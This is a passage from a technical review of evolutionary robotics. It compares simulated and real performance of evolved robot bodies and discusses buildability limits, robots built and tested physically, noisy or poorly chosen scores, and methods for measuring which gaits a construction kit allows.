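where L_real and L_sim are the real and simulated lift and L_max is the highest simulated lift of any wing. A negative D means that the simulator promised too much. They measured complexity as

C = ½(B/B_max + S/S_max),

where B is the number of blades, S is the span, and B_max and S_max are the largest values among the designs.

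Rosser and colleagues had expected the error to grow steadily with complexity, because each extra blade would add its own inaccuracy. It stayed fairly small up to a complexity of about 0.6, apart from two wings that did much better than predicted, and then became much worse. They suggest that small errors in the blades compound one another in the more complex wings. These six evolved wings show the pattern:

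| Wing | Span (mm) | Complexity | Simulated lift (g) | Real lift (g) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV-C | 308 | 0.54 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 0.52 |
| EV-E | 365 | 0.60 | 7.0 | 6.3 | −0.05 |
| EV-G | 393 | 0.62 | 8.0 | 7.2 | −0.06 |
| EV-H | 479 | 0.71 | 12.3 | 2.3 | −0.72 |
| EV-J | 454 | 0.76 | 13.0 | 4.5 | −0.61 |
| EV-M | 526 | 0.92 | 13.9 | 4.4 | −0.68 |

In the full results, the wing with the highest simulated lift of the 16 was EV-M, which produced 4.4 grams in reality. A maximum span of 400 mm would have excluded the six most complex wings and left EV-G in first place, with a real lift of 7.2 grams. The limit would therefore have increased the real lift by 64% without any change to the simulator. It would also have reduced the largest overestimate from 10 grams to 0.8 grams.

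This is the best evidence here that restricting the body can prevent exploits. But every excluded wing was buildable, so the benefit would have come from limiting the span, not from requiring the wings to be buildable. A workshop that couldn't make wings longer than 400 mm would have gained the same benefit by luck. The researchers could choose that limit deliberately only after building wings on both sides of it.

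Even with the span limit, selecting wings by simulated lift would have missed the best one, EV-C. It produced 10.1 grams of real lift, but its simulated lift ranked 14th among all 16 wings and eighth among the ten within the limit. Rosser and colleagues think that wake capture gave it the extra lift. If they are right, adding this effect to the simulator could raise EV-C's simulated lift relative to the other wings, which a span limit could not do. Nobody has tested whether this would also correct the long wings' scores.

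The complexity measure combines span with the number of blades, and the longer wings usually had more blades, so the experiment does not show which of the two caused the errors. It also used only one simulator, and Rosser and colleagues leave open whether a more detailed airflow simulation would show the same sudden loss of accuracy.

### An experiment that changes both

A direct comparison would need at least two sets of permitted bodies and two simulators, and existing work has not done this. Researchers dealing with vibrating voxel robots raised the minimum size and repaired the floor contact together, without measuring the effect of each change separately. In *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior*, Buckingham and Bongard (2017) describe a system in which controllers and bodies move through increasingly accurate simulators and finally to a 3D printer. They implemented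 the transfer between simulators, but not the printing or the feedback from real robots.

The experiment would have four groups, each with the same number of independent evolutionary runs. Researchers would build the winner of every run and measure its real score. If A, B, C and D are the average real scores of the groups, the design looks like this:

| | Original simulator | Corrected simulator |
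|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted bodies | A | B |
| Restricted bodies | C | D |

The gain from restriction alone is C − A, and the gain from correction alone is B − A. The remaining quantity,

D − B − C + A,

measures whether the remedies work better together than their separate gains would suggest. In the example with Ghost and Buzzer, an unbuildable winner counts as zero, so A and B are 0, C is 5 and D is 35. Correction alone gains nothing and restriction alone gains 5, but the combination gains 35.

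The comparison would be fair only if both remedies took about the same effort. One team could spend a fixed number of hours choosing and programming the restrictions, while another spent the same number measuring parts and correcting the simulator. Otherwise a careless restriction might do worse than a simulator that took far longer to improve, or the reverse.

The researchers should also build some designs with middling scores. If the search exploits errors in the simulator, the winners should lose a larger share of their simulated scores than the middling designs. If both lose the same share, the simulator is inaccurate but the search is probably not exploiting its errors. At least one of the test floors should be new to the team correcting the simulator, since Schaff and colleagues found that transfer was best where the friction was familiar.

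The experiment needs a manageable number of robots. Suppose the real scores within each group have a standard deviation of s, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size s at the 5% significance level. The difference must then be about 2.8 times its standard error. With n robots per group, C − B, which compares the two remedies directly, has a standard error of s√(2/n), so it needs about 16 robots per group. The combined effect has a standard error of 2s/√n, so it needs about 32 per group, or 128 in all.

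Nehme and colleagues built 135 robots in an estimated 240 hours, including repairs and testing. With EMERGE's magnetic modules, assembling 128 robots at the median rate would take about seven hours. These modules would suit a comparison between larger and smaller sets of buildable bodies, for example with and without a limit on modules per limb. To test the buildability requirement itself, the unrestricted groups would also have to include unbuildable bodies, and the winners in those groups would often score zero because they could not be built and tested.

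## What changes when every body is built and tested?

Evolution can also work without simulated scores if someone builds every candidate and measures how it moves. This rules out designs that exploit errors in the simulated physics and designs that nobody can build. But construction limits how many bodies the search can try, and a real test can also produce a misleading score.

### A robot arm that builds robots

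In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) ran five experiments in which a robot arm built and tested small crawlers. Each experiment had ten generations of ten crawlers, for a total of 500 across the five experiments.

The arm used hot glue to join cubes of two kinds. An active cube was 6 cm wide and weighed 160 grams. It contained a battery, a radio link and a motor that swung one of the cube's faces back and forth by up to 40 degrees. A passive cube was a 3 cm block of wood.

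The genotype was a set of assembly instructions made up of one to five genes. Each gene specified how the arm should turn the unfinished robot, which cube to pick up, how to turn that cube, and where to glue it on the top surface, as well as the size and timing of the motor's swing. In an example with three genes, the arm puts down an active cube, glues a wooden one on top, tips the pair on its side, and glues a second active cube to the surface that now faces up. Because the arm can tip the structure between steps, it can attach parts to several sides while always gluing from above.

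The arm then carried the robot to a test area, where an overhead camera measured how far it moved in eight seconds, or four in the later experiments. The program bred the next generation mainly from the faster robots, and a person took the old ones apart and removed the glue. Each robot took about ten minutes to design, build and test, according to *On the origin of (robot) species*, a University of Cambridge news article.

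Brodbeck and colleagues report the average speed of the three best robots in the first and last generations:

| Ground | Conditions | First (cm/s) | Last (cm/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | Five tests per robot | 1.6 | 2.9 | 81% |
| Carpet | Each design built three times | 1.3 | 2.9 | 123% |
| Carpet | Motor settings fixed, so only the body evolved | 3.1 | 6.2 | 100% |
| Foam | Body and motor settings evolved | 2.8 | 6.7 | 139% |
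| Foam | Motor settings fixed, good starting designs, human help | 5.0 | 7.2 | 44% |

The third row shows that changes to the body alone could double the speed. But the researchers ran each experiment only once and did not compare evolution with building 100 random robots. The news article also states that building the robots gave better results than simulation would have, but the paper contains no simulated speeds to support this.

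### Rules and failed builds

The system still used a computer model of each body, but only to check whether the arm could build it. The arm's gripper could hold at most 550 grams, which allowed three active cubes (480 grams) but not four (640 grams). A robot also had to fit within 30 cm in each direction, and its motors had to turn without swinging a face into a neighbouring cube. If a mutated genotype broke a rule, the program discarded it and tried another mutation. It discarded about 19% of the mutants of one-gene designs and 55% of those of three-gene designs.

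The unfinished robot also had to balance after every assembly step. This excluded some bodies that would stand once complete. For example, a robot with a heavy arm on each side may tip over when only one arm is attached.

About 4% of builds failed despite the checks, for example because the glue did not hold or the arm knocked something over. A failed build scored zero, so a fast design can die out because of one bad joint. If failures occur at random, about one generation in three loses at least one of its ten robots.

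To measure how much variety the rules removed, Brodbeck and colleagues generated 1.25 million random genotypes and sorted the resulting bodies by compactness and number of cubes. They expressed variety as an effective number of types,

N = e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p,

and p is the share of bodies in each type. Four equally common types give N = 4, but if one of the four accounts for 97% of the bodies and the others for 1% each, N is only about 1.2. With all the arm's limits in force, N was 8.9. Without the balance rule it rose to 23.2, and with no limits at all to 35.6.

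In the last experiment, a person steadied unbalanced robots while the arm built them. The effective number of types among the real robots was 10.5, compared with 4.0 to 7.7 in the other four experiments, and the final speed was the highest of the five. But that experiment also started from proven designs and added or removed cubes more often, so allowing unbalanced robots may not explain the extra speed. The count of random bodies is better evidence about variety, because only the rules changed in that comparison.

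### A robot that adjusts its own legs

Each test lasted only a few seconds, so the arm spent most of the ten minutes on construction. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (Nygaard, Martin and colleagues, 2018) avoided construction by evolving a robot that changes its own shape. The 5.5 kg, four-legged robot has small motors that can lengthen the upper leg by 25 mm and the lower leg by 95 mm. Evolution varied these two lengths and eight gait settings. The number and position of the legs were fixed, so every candidate was a taller or shorter version of the same robot, and none needed a buildability check.

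In each trial, the robot walked 1.5 metres forwards and then back, using the same gait in reverse. The researchers averaged the two scores to cancel out small differences between the robot's left and right sides. They reported that a trial took no more than about 60 seconds, including adjusting the legs. However, the legs change length by only about 1 mm per second, so adjusting the lower leg over its whole range would take longer than 60 seconds. A person had to step in every one to five minutes, when the robot fell or came too close to the edge of the test area.

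The researchers scored speed and stability separately, and the algorithm kept a range of compromises between them. They ran 192 trials at the normal 14.8 volts and 192 at 12 volts. The lower voltage cut the motors' torque and speed by about 20%. The fastest robots reached about 9 metres per minute at 14.8 volts and just over 6 at 12. In the final generations, the robots used on average 50% of the available leg extension at 14.8 volts but only 35% at 12. A shorter leg works like a lower gear, because the same motor torque produces more force at the foot.

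Even this narrow range of bodies therefore let evolution respond to weaker motors, without anyone having to model the motors. The benefit for top speed was small. When the researchers ran one of the fastest robots from the 14.8-volt runs at 12 volts, it still reached 5.59 metres per minute, not far below the best speed evolved at that voltage.

### How many bodies can a laboratory afford?

The arithmetic is simple. If building or adjusting a body takes time b, and each of r tests takes time t, one machine can evaluate

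N = T/(b + rt)

bodies in a working time of T. For freely shaped bodies, b is by far the largest term. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, whose manufacturing rules limited its printed skeletons, later timed its automatic production line. Printing a skeleton took 4 hours and 3 minutes on average, the printer then needed about 25 minutes to cool, and the arm attached the remaining parts in 3 to 6 minutes. The project expects to make about ten robots in a working week.

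With one machine and a 40-hour week, matching the roughly 100,000 trials of a Golem run would take between ten months and two centuries:

| Method | Time per body | 100 bodies | 100,000 bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the legs | Up to about 1 minute | Under 2 hours | 42 weeks |
| Glue cubes together | About 10 minutes | 17 hours | 8 years |
| Print and assemble | About 4½ hours | 10 weeks | 192 years |

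These estimates leave out repairs, and the first also leaves out the time people spend picking the robot up. More machines would help. Eight gluing arms could build 100,000 robots in a year, but people would have to take every robot apart.

Evolution managed with 100 robots partly because Brodbeck and colleagues began with cubes that already had working motors, whereas Golem started from nothing. The best robots in the Brodbeck team's first generations moved at 1.3 cm per second or more. Likewise, the four-legged robot's gait program made it step from the first trial. With so few trials, a less restricted search might never have found a body that moved.

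Faster construction usually means less variety, as with Moreno and Faiña's magnetic modules. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project considered cutting parts by machine, which would restrict their shapes, and reusing printed pieces, which saves time only when a later robot needs the same piece.

A new body may also need practice before it gets a fair score. *Real-World Robot Evolution* explains that a robot can inherit a body and a controller that do not match, for instance when the body has motors that the controller cannot drive. When the Autonomous Robot Evolution project evolved physical robots, it therefore gave each one 100 trials: ten with the controller from simulation, 80 with variations of it, and ten with the best variation. The project built only 20 robots, five in each of four generations, and used simulated evolution to produce the candidates for each generation.

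Brodbeck and colleagues also suggest using simulation to pick promising candidates for construction. Physical results can then be used to correct the next round of designs, as when AI agents redesigned brick robots after seeing films of the robots' failures. However, selection in simulation can again favour bodies that exploit the simulator's errors. Building these bodies exposes their false scores but uses up part of the budget.

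### Lucky scores

A search that keeps the highest scores also favors measurement errors that raise them. Suppose ten robots all travel at 3 cm per second, but single tests vary around this speed with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm per second. The best of the ten scores will average about 3.8 cm per second. Averaging five tests per robot lowers the best score to about 3.3.

*Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits with Two Quadruped Robots* (Hornby, Takamura and colleagues, 2005) describes evolving gaits for Sony's robot dogs, which had fixed bodies and measured their own progress with a distance sensor. A wrong reading sometimes gave a poor gait a high score, and the search then bred from it. Only a gait with a higher score could replace an existing one, so a false high score could have survived for a long time. The researchers averaged three trials for each gait and tested it again once it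 had been a parent four times.

Repeating a test on the same robot does not remove an error that is the same every time. A robot with one unusually strong motor will do well in every test, but a copy with a different motor may not. In their first carpet experiment, Brodbeck and colleagues built each design three times, moved the motors to different positions each time, and used the median speed. This tests the design more fairly, but it triples the construction work.

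### Designs that suit one machine or one floor

The first gaits that Hornby and colleagues evolved often worked differently on another robot dog of the same model or on another surface. The researchers then evolved gaits on a carpet with plastic rods across it, which tripped dogs that dragged their feet. In tests with three dogs on four surfaces, the best of these gaits was faster on every surface than one evolved on plain carpet. Sony used a later gait evolved on the rough surface in the consumer version of its AIBO robot. Varying the real floor has much the same purpose as varying friction in a simulator, and it also exposes the robot to real contact.

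Evolution can fit a design closely to one machine's faults. Hunt, Hornby and Lohn (2005), in *Toward Evolved Flight*, attached a flapping model aircraft with a 1.17-metre wingspan to a rotating arm and evolved its throttle and tail position. The best throttle setting was 75 to 80%, although they had expected full throttle to be fastest. The model's wings travelled slightly further above the body than below it, which pushed its nose down. Faster flapping pushed the nose down harder, so the tail had to tilt more to compensate, and the extra drag slowed the aircraft. A model with even wingbeats might need a different setting.

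The machine may also change during the search. As the gears and hinges of the flapping aircraft wore, its top speed fell from about 6.1 to 5.2 metres per second. A setting tested at the end would have needed to be about 18% better to score the same as one tested at the start. After a screw fell out and the researchers repaired the hinge, they could not adequately reproduce their earlier results. Nygaard, Nordmoen and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Real-World Experiments with DyRET*, report that the motors of their four-legged robot weaken as they heat up. Always testing candidates in the same order can therefore favour the early ones.

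### Bad scores in the real world

Physical testing does not correct a badly chosen score. For example, a stack of three active cubes is 18 cm tall and 6 cm wide. If its motors tipped it over, its centre would move 12 cm horizontally, a score of 3 cm per second in a four-second test. The best three robots in the first generation of the fourth experiment averaged 2.8 cm per second. The stack would also pass the balance rule, because it is stable until the motors start. This case is hypothetical, and the four successful robots that Brodbeck and colleagues tracked in detail did travel across the floor.

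Legged robots can also score well by sprinting briefly and then falling. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) describes this as a common result of rewarding speed. It rewards straight-line distance instead, because a robot that falls early does not get far.

Hunt and colleagues documented the effects of a poorly chosen score on a physical machine, a flapping aircraft attached to a rotating arm. In a second set of runs, they rewarded the aircraft for its speed divided by its motor power. Evolution settled on slow flapping and a low forward speed, because the score did not include lift and the arm kept the aircraft from crashing. Even in the runs that rewarded speed alone, the aircraft reached only about 6.1 metres per second, below the 6.7 it needs to stay in the air by itself, partly because of the arm's drag. For the next phase, the researchers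 planned to measure lift and accept only settings with which the aircraft could fly without the arm.

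## Which unusual ways of moving are lost?

A restriction on the body can remove good gaits as well as exploits. But a gait can be missing from an experiment for other reasons too, and the reason determines what would bring it back:

| Why the gait is missing | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Real physics forbids it | Sims's swimmers, which gained energy by twitching | Simulate it more accurately, or build it |
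| The parts cannot produce it | A leg with a hip, a knee and an ankle, when the cables allow only two joints in a chain | Calculate the forces, power and range of movement it needs |
| The parts may allow it, but the simulator excludes it | Jumping in Golem | Simulate a hand-made design with a model that includes the missing effect |
| The parts and the simulator allow it, but the search does not find it | A brick robot that hangs from a rope | Find one by another method, using the same parts and simulator |

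No physical robot could swim the way the twitching swimmers do, so excluding them loses nothing. The other gaits are real losses, and an engineer would need new parts, a different simulator or a better search to recover them.

Lacking a part does not always rule out a gait. Golem had no springs, but a robot without springs can still jump if its motors are strong enough, as Yu and colleagues' single module does.

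### Jumping in Golem

Golem's simulator allowed only balanced poses, so its solver would have lowered a robot in mid-air to the floor at once. Lipson and Pollack accepted this limit because slow motion was easier to transfer to real robots and still allowed many kinds of crawling.

Whether the parts could have produced a jump depends on the motors. If an actuator pushes a robot of mass m upwards over a distance s, and the robot then rises a further height h, the average force must be

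F = mg(1 + h/s).

For the robot to rise 1 cm after a 1 cm push, the actuator must push with a force of twice the robot's weight. The robot leaves the ground at 0.44 metres per second, so the push lasts 0.045 seconds. If Golem's stepper motors were too weak or too slow for this, the parts also ruled out a direct jump. A slow motor could still have powered an indirect jump by gradually loading a shallow frame until it snapped through to the other side. The solver could represent the frame before and after the snap, but it discarded the energy that the snap released.

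Leaving momentum out of the simulation kept simulated robots from gaining false energy, but it also gave a robot that could jump in reality no chance of scoring well. Even a very permissive rule about parts could not have restored jumping.

### Four materials and a pattern-making network

The voxel robots of Cheney and colleagues show how much the available materials affect which gaits evolve. A compositional pattern-producing network generates each robot. One of its outputs determines whether a cell is filled, and the largest of four others determines the cell's material. If the filled cells form separate pieces, the program keeps only the most central one. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project later used the same kind of network for its skeletons.

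The network's nodes compute simple functions such as sines and bell curves. A bell curve is symmetrical about its centre, so it tends to produce symmetrical bodies, while a sine wave tends to produce repeated parts. The networks begin small and gain nodes as they evolve, so bodies start as simple shapes and become more detailed.

For comparison, the researchers also evolved robots with a direct encoding, which stored five numbers for every cell, or 5,000 in all. Each experiment had 35 runs of 1,000 generations, with 30 robots per generation. The network-encoded robots improved greatly, especially in the early generations, but the directly encoded ones hardly improved. The networks produced large patches of muscle that swelled together, whereas the direct encoding scattered muscle cells that often worked against their neighbours.

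The direct encoding could describe any arrangement of the cells, including the fast bodies that the networks produced. The materials and the simulator also allowed those bodies, so they were missing from the direct encoding's results because the search failed to find them.

The researchers also tested the effect of adding the four materials one at a time. Both muscles changed their volume by 20%, in opposite rhythms:

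| Materials available | Effect of the latest addition on distance | Gaits that became possible |
|---|---|---|
| One muscle | – | Simple jumping and bouncing |
| Muscle and soft tissue | Significant increase | More complex jumping, and walking with a hinged body |
| Two muscles and soft tissue | Significant increase | Most of the common gaits |
| Two muscles, soft and stiff tissue | No significant change | A few more, such as a gallop on long, stiffened legs |

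With only one muscle, the robots stopped improving early. The stiff tissue widened the range of possible gaits, but the evolved robots seldom used it. These results concern simulated robots on a flat floor, but they show that removing a material can reduce both the distance robots travel and the variety of their gaits.

### Gaits that appeared when the score changed

Cheney and colleagues then kept all four materials and changed the score. One version rewarded distance alone. The other three reduced the score according to the total number of cells, the number of muscle cells, or the number of faces where two cells touched. Robots travelled roughly the same distance under all four rules, although those penalised for muscle did significantly worse than those with no penalty.

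The gaits changed much more. The researchers wrote definitions of six common types and sorted the evolved robots by watching them. The last column below gives the likely number of muscle rhythms each needs, judging by the bodies and by the materials with which the gaits first appeared:

| Gait | How the robot moves | Muscle rhythms |
|---|---|---|
| L-Walker | Opens and closes an L-shaped body at the bend | One |
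| Incher | Arches its back to draw up its hind leg, then stretches forwards | Two |
| Push-Pull | Pushes with a large hind leg, then twists or tips its front end to pull itself along | Probably two |
| Jitter | Bounces the rear of a long body up and down | One |
| Jumper | Springs up from an upright position and tilts as it falls | One |
| Wings | Brings two arms forwards, then pushes them down and out to the sides | Probably two |

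Less common robots trotted by moving opposite legs together, or pulled themselves along with a trunk-like appendage. On a floor with raised rings, one robot evolved "teeth" that hooked onto the rings.

The Jitter, Jumper and Wings gaits appeared only when the score penalised cells, muscle or contacts, and in none of the 35 runs without a penalty, although the materials and simulator were the same. An experiment with one score can therefore miss gaits that its materials and simulator allow. It can also miss gaits by chance, since a gait that evolves in 8% of runs has about a 5% probability of not appearing in any of 35 runs.

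The researchers also asked several scientists to design fast robots by hand from the same materials. None of their designs beat the evolved robots, but too few people took part to draw firm conclusions.

### Which of these gaits could anyone build?

The only physical soft robot Cheney and colleagues show is an earlier one by Hiller and Lipson, which moved inside a pressure chamber. The robot's volume changed by 20%, the same as the simulated muscle. But the chamber provided only one signal, so it would have suited only the L-Walker, Jitter and Jumper gaits, which can work with one muscle.

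Simulated robots with one muscle and soft tissue correspond to those the chamber could drive. Adding a second muscle made them travel significantly further and gave them most of the common gaits. This comparison gives a rough estimate of how much the chamber's single signal would have reduced the robots' distance and range of gaits, but nobody tested the same contrast with physical robots.

A single signal would also have to be fast enough to make the robot leave the floor. Suppose a robot is 10 cm tall and its height swings by 6% in each direction, so that its centre of mass moves 3 mm up and down. To leave the floor, its downward acceleration must exceed gravity, which requires more than about nine cycles per second. A body that bounces at its natural frequency could jump at a lower rate, because the bounce would build up over several cycles. Without that build-up, the silicone cubes of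 Kriegman and colleagues, which ran at four cycles per second, would have been too slow to make a robot of this size jump.

Builders could now use separate pumps to drive two groups of silicone cubes in opposite rhythms, much as three pressure regulators drove the legs of Schaff and colleagues' crawlers. The pattern-making networks also simplify the plumbing, although nobody chose them for that reason. Each connected group of active cubes needs only one tube, so a robot with a few large patches of muscle needs far fewer tubes than one with scattered muscle cells.

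Size is still a problem. A 400-cell body would use as many silicone cubes as 50 of the robots in the existing kit, cost about $622 in materials, and weigh nearly half a kilogram. The cube walls also buckle when the cubes shrink, so the builders would probably have to use only the swelling half of the muscle's stroke. Smaller versions of the Incher or Wings look feasible with current parts, but they might not reproduce the evolved gaits, because some silicone robots have crawled in the opposite direction from their simulated versions.

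### What restricted kits still produced

A small set of parts can still allow unusual movement. Lipson and Pollack describe simulated Golem robots that crawled by thrusting their left and right limbs alternately while the body rested on the floor. Some moved sideways like crabs, using parts that slid against each other, and others shifted their point of friction from side to side. The three robots they built moved by ratcheting, dragging and pushing with two side limbs. All of these gaits came from bars, ball joints and actuators, without sensors or momentum.

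Schaff and colleagues' best soft crawler came from an even simpler kit, a disk with identical legs. For comparison, they used an expert's robot with two front legs and two hind legs, which bent in turn. It relied on small differences in friction to avoid sliding back as far as it had moved forwards. The best learned robot had unevenly arranged legs. When they bent, the body rolled onto its side, and the front leg slipped forwards instead of pushing the robot back. This robot slid back about 0.7 cm per step, compared with 1.2 cm for the expert's robot.

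Schaff and colleagues attribute the slip to the front leg's smaller area of contact with the floor. That may be true of the real robot, but their simulator used Coulomb's law of friction, in which contact area has no effect. In simulation, the front leg probably slipped because the tilt took weight off it. However, the built robot came within 1 cm of its simulated distance, so the pivot was not merely a simulator exploit.

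Four of the five best learned robots had asymmetrical bodies, and the fifth had an asymmetrical gait because one leg had its own pressure regulator. All five inflated their hind legs first, whereas the expert's robot inflated its front legs first. The kit of identical legs therefore allowed a way of moving that the expert had not used.

### When the search is too narrow

A search can fail even when the available bricks and motors are good enough for the task. In the brick robot study by Nehme and colleagues, a genetic algorithm with access to the whole inventory solved none of the 30 obstacle tasks. Four AI coding agents, using the same inventory and simulator, succeeded in 77 of their 120 attempts at these tasks within the same limit of 30 simulations.

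The agents designed robots with legs, long booms and wheel-legs, and trolleys that travelled along a rope. Some robots of each broad kind then crossed the real course, so not all the designs exploited the simulator. The genetic algorithm built only vehicles with wheels or treads.

The failure had at least two causes. The algorithm kept a population of only six robots, so 30 simulations allowed about five generations. It also described each robot with 98 numbers, which set the size of a chassis, the motor program and up to 12 building steps, such as adding an axle, a tread or an arm. Vehicles were easy to describe with these steps, but most of the agents' other machines were difficult or impossible to describe, and a longer search would not have found the impossible ones.

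Genetic and random search together succeeded in three of 20 runs when given ten times as many simulations on the easiest obstacles, so having too few simulations was part of the problem. The AI agents also began with engineering knowledge and a much freer way of describing robots, so the comparison does not show that evolution is generally worse than AI agents.

The agents also missed possible designs. In 22 runs, an agent failed a task that another agent had passed, and the failing agent never tried the type of machine that had worked. Even many failures therefore cannot prove that a kit doesn't allow a solution.

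### Measuring what is missing

An ordinary search keeps only the highest-scoring bodies, so counting them gives a poor estimate of what a kit can do. *Search Space Analysis of Evolvable Robot Morphologies* (2018) instead describes modular bodies with eight measurements and uses novelty search to find a diverse set of them, without scoring them on any task.

The study compared a direct encoding with a generative (indirect) one and found no significant difference in the diversity of the bodies. Both sets were very diverse, but some traits were more common than others. A diversity score can hide this kind of bias, so researchers also have to check which bodies are rare or absent.

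Another method, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive of robots in a grid, where each cell holds the best robot found so far with a particular combination of features. A new robot has to beat only the robot in its own cell. A slow robot with eight joints can therefore survive alongside a fast one with three, and the slow robot's descendants may become fast later.

*MAP-Elites Enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2021) tested this with simulated robots made of up to 20 modules based on EMERGE. MAP-Elites sorted the robots into a grid by their numbers of moving and fixed modules. The study compared it with a search that rewarded only distance and one that rewarded distance and diversity as separate goals, running each of the three methods 30 times.

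The distance-only search kept finding the same few body types. The search with diversity goals found more types, but only MAP-Elites consistently filled every cell. MAP-Elites also found the robots that travelled furthest. All three searches used the same modules, so the distance-only search could have built the bodies it missed.

The missing bodies mattered when the researchers moved the populations to two new courses with obstacles. The MAP-Elites population adapted best. The other two searches did as well as MAP-Elites when they started from its population instead of their own.

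However, a full archive can include robots that would not work when built. The simulator could not represent magnetic connections that break, and breakage was the most common cause of short distances in the tests of real EMERGE robots. The archive can also lose unusual gaits because its grid sorts robots by body. Two robots with the same numbers of modules belong in the same cell even if one walks and the other rolls, and the archive keeps only the faster one.

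To measure lost gaits, an archive would need features of the movement itself, such as how often the robot leaves the ground or turns over. In an invented example, three searches fill an archive with one cell for each way of moving. The numbers are simulated distances in centimetres, and a dash means that the search found nothing:

| Way of moving | Any simulated body, MAP-Elites | Kit, distance only | Kit, MAP-Elites |
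|---|---|---|---|
| Drags its body | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Walks with its body raised | 50 | – | 38 |
| Rolls | 45 | – | 30 |
| Hops | 60 | – | – |
| Vibrates along the floor | 90 | – | – |

If a better contact model shows that the vibrating robot would barely move, its row drops out, because the kit hasn't excluded a gait that would work in reality. MAP-Elites finds three of the four remaining gaits with the kit, so the kit allows walking and rolling. The distance-only search finds only one of the four with the same kit, which would make the kit look very limited if that were the only search used.

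Coverage is the number of filled cells. The quality-diversity score is the sum of the scores in those cells, which is 195 for unrestricted bodies and 102 for the kit with MAP-Elites. Hopping accounts for 60 points of the difference, and the kit's slower versions of the other gaits account for the remaining 33. These scores do not prove that the kit cannot hop. An engineer would still have to check whether the simulator allows hopping and try to design a hopper by hand.

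### Bones inside soft bodies

Some recent work widens the range of possible bodies instead of choosing from existing parts. *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* combines soft tissue with rigid, jointed bones. In Cheney and colleagues' robots, the bones were only about ten times as stiff as the soft tissue. The bodies had no joints, so stiffer bones prevented the muscles from bending them.

Stiff materials also take more computation to simulate. Animal bone is about ten million times as stiff as fat. If a simulator treated both as elastic beams of the same density, bone would need time steps about 3,000 times shorter than fat. The newer simulator treats each bone as a single rigid body and uses elastic beams only for the soft tissue. Hinges between the bones contain the motors, and the tissue bends and stretches around them.

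Each body fits into a lattice of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, more than 260 times as many as Cheney and colleagues used. A program generates example bodies from star-shaped skeletons, and a neural network learns to compress each body into 512 numbers and reconstruct it. Evolution then changes the 512 numbers. Another program adds joints to each new body and covers any exposed bone with soft tissue. The evolved bodies can look very different from the training examples, and some have holes through their bones.

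The 64 robots in each generation share one neural-network controller, which uses measurements from the bones, joints and soft tissue to set the angle of each joint. The controller continues to learn as the bodies evolve. Each robot's score is its best performance during 20 rounds of training.

On flat ground, searching this large design space produced snakes with only two joints, which moved quickly and were easy to control. The researchers let the search run for 100 generations to see whether legs would appear, but it kept producing snakes. They then changed the score to penalise robots for keeping much of their body within 5 cm of the ground. Robots with more joints evolved, and the best lifted its body on legs.

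The terrain also mattered. On ground with potholes, robots evolved broad feet that pushed and pulled against the sides of the holes. On a mountain slope, the best bodies were slightly more complex than the snakes. The results show that a wider design space can still produce a simple gait if the score favours it, but with only two runs in each of the four settings, they do not show how reliably these bodies appear.

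This space also has limits unrelated to manufacture. Evolution ranked any body with fewer than two joints or less than 20% bone very low. The simulator did not model collisions between rigid parts, so robots could not have external claws, horns or shells, and it did not model fluids, so they could not swim. Nobody has built any of the evolved designs. According to the 2024 paper, 3D printers were beginning to make soft bodies that had internal skeletons and could flex their muscles, but those bodies could not yet travel.

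*RoboMorph* (2024) expands the search for designs more than the range of parts. A language model proposes modular robots within a grammar, a set of rules for joining the modules, and evolution selects among them. In simulation, the method produced four-legged robots with wheels, six-legged robots and low crawlers, and it matched or beat an earlier graph-search method on several terrains. The grammar still determined which bodies were possible, and the researchers left manufacturing limits for later work.

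Adding one custom part is a smaller step. When the agents in Nehme and colleagues' study failed a task, they could design a part for a 3D printer and run another 30 simulations. They then solved nine of the 43 tasks they had failed. The printed part may have provided shapes that the bricks could not, but the extra simulations could also explain some of the successes. The agents also tried new types of machine more often when the part became available, so the part may have helped partly by making them reconsider their designs.

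### Lost bodies and lost gaits

The direct evidence on buildability rules is about the variety of bodies. Brodbeck and colleagues measured how much their robot arm's limits reduced the variety of random bodies, and Buchanan and colleagues compared novelty search with and without repairs for manufacturing faults. Neither group measured how many gaits the rules removed.

Cheney and colleagues compared gaits as they added materials, but none of their sets of materials was a tested construction kit. *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* has no restricted version for comparison. None of these experiments compared the gaits of robots evolved with and without a buildability rule, using the same search and simulator.

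The number of lost bodies does not measure how many gaits are lost, because many bodies can share one gait. Medvet and colleagues sorted thousands of moving voxel robots into three gaits. A buildability rule might have excluded most of those bodies without eliminating any gait, or eliminated a whole gait by excluding a few unusual bodies.
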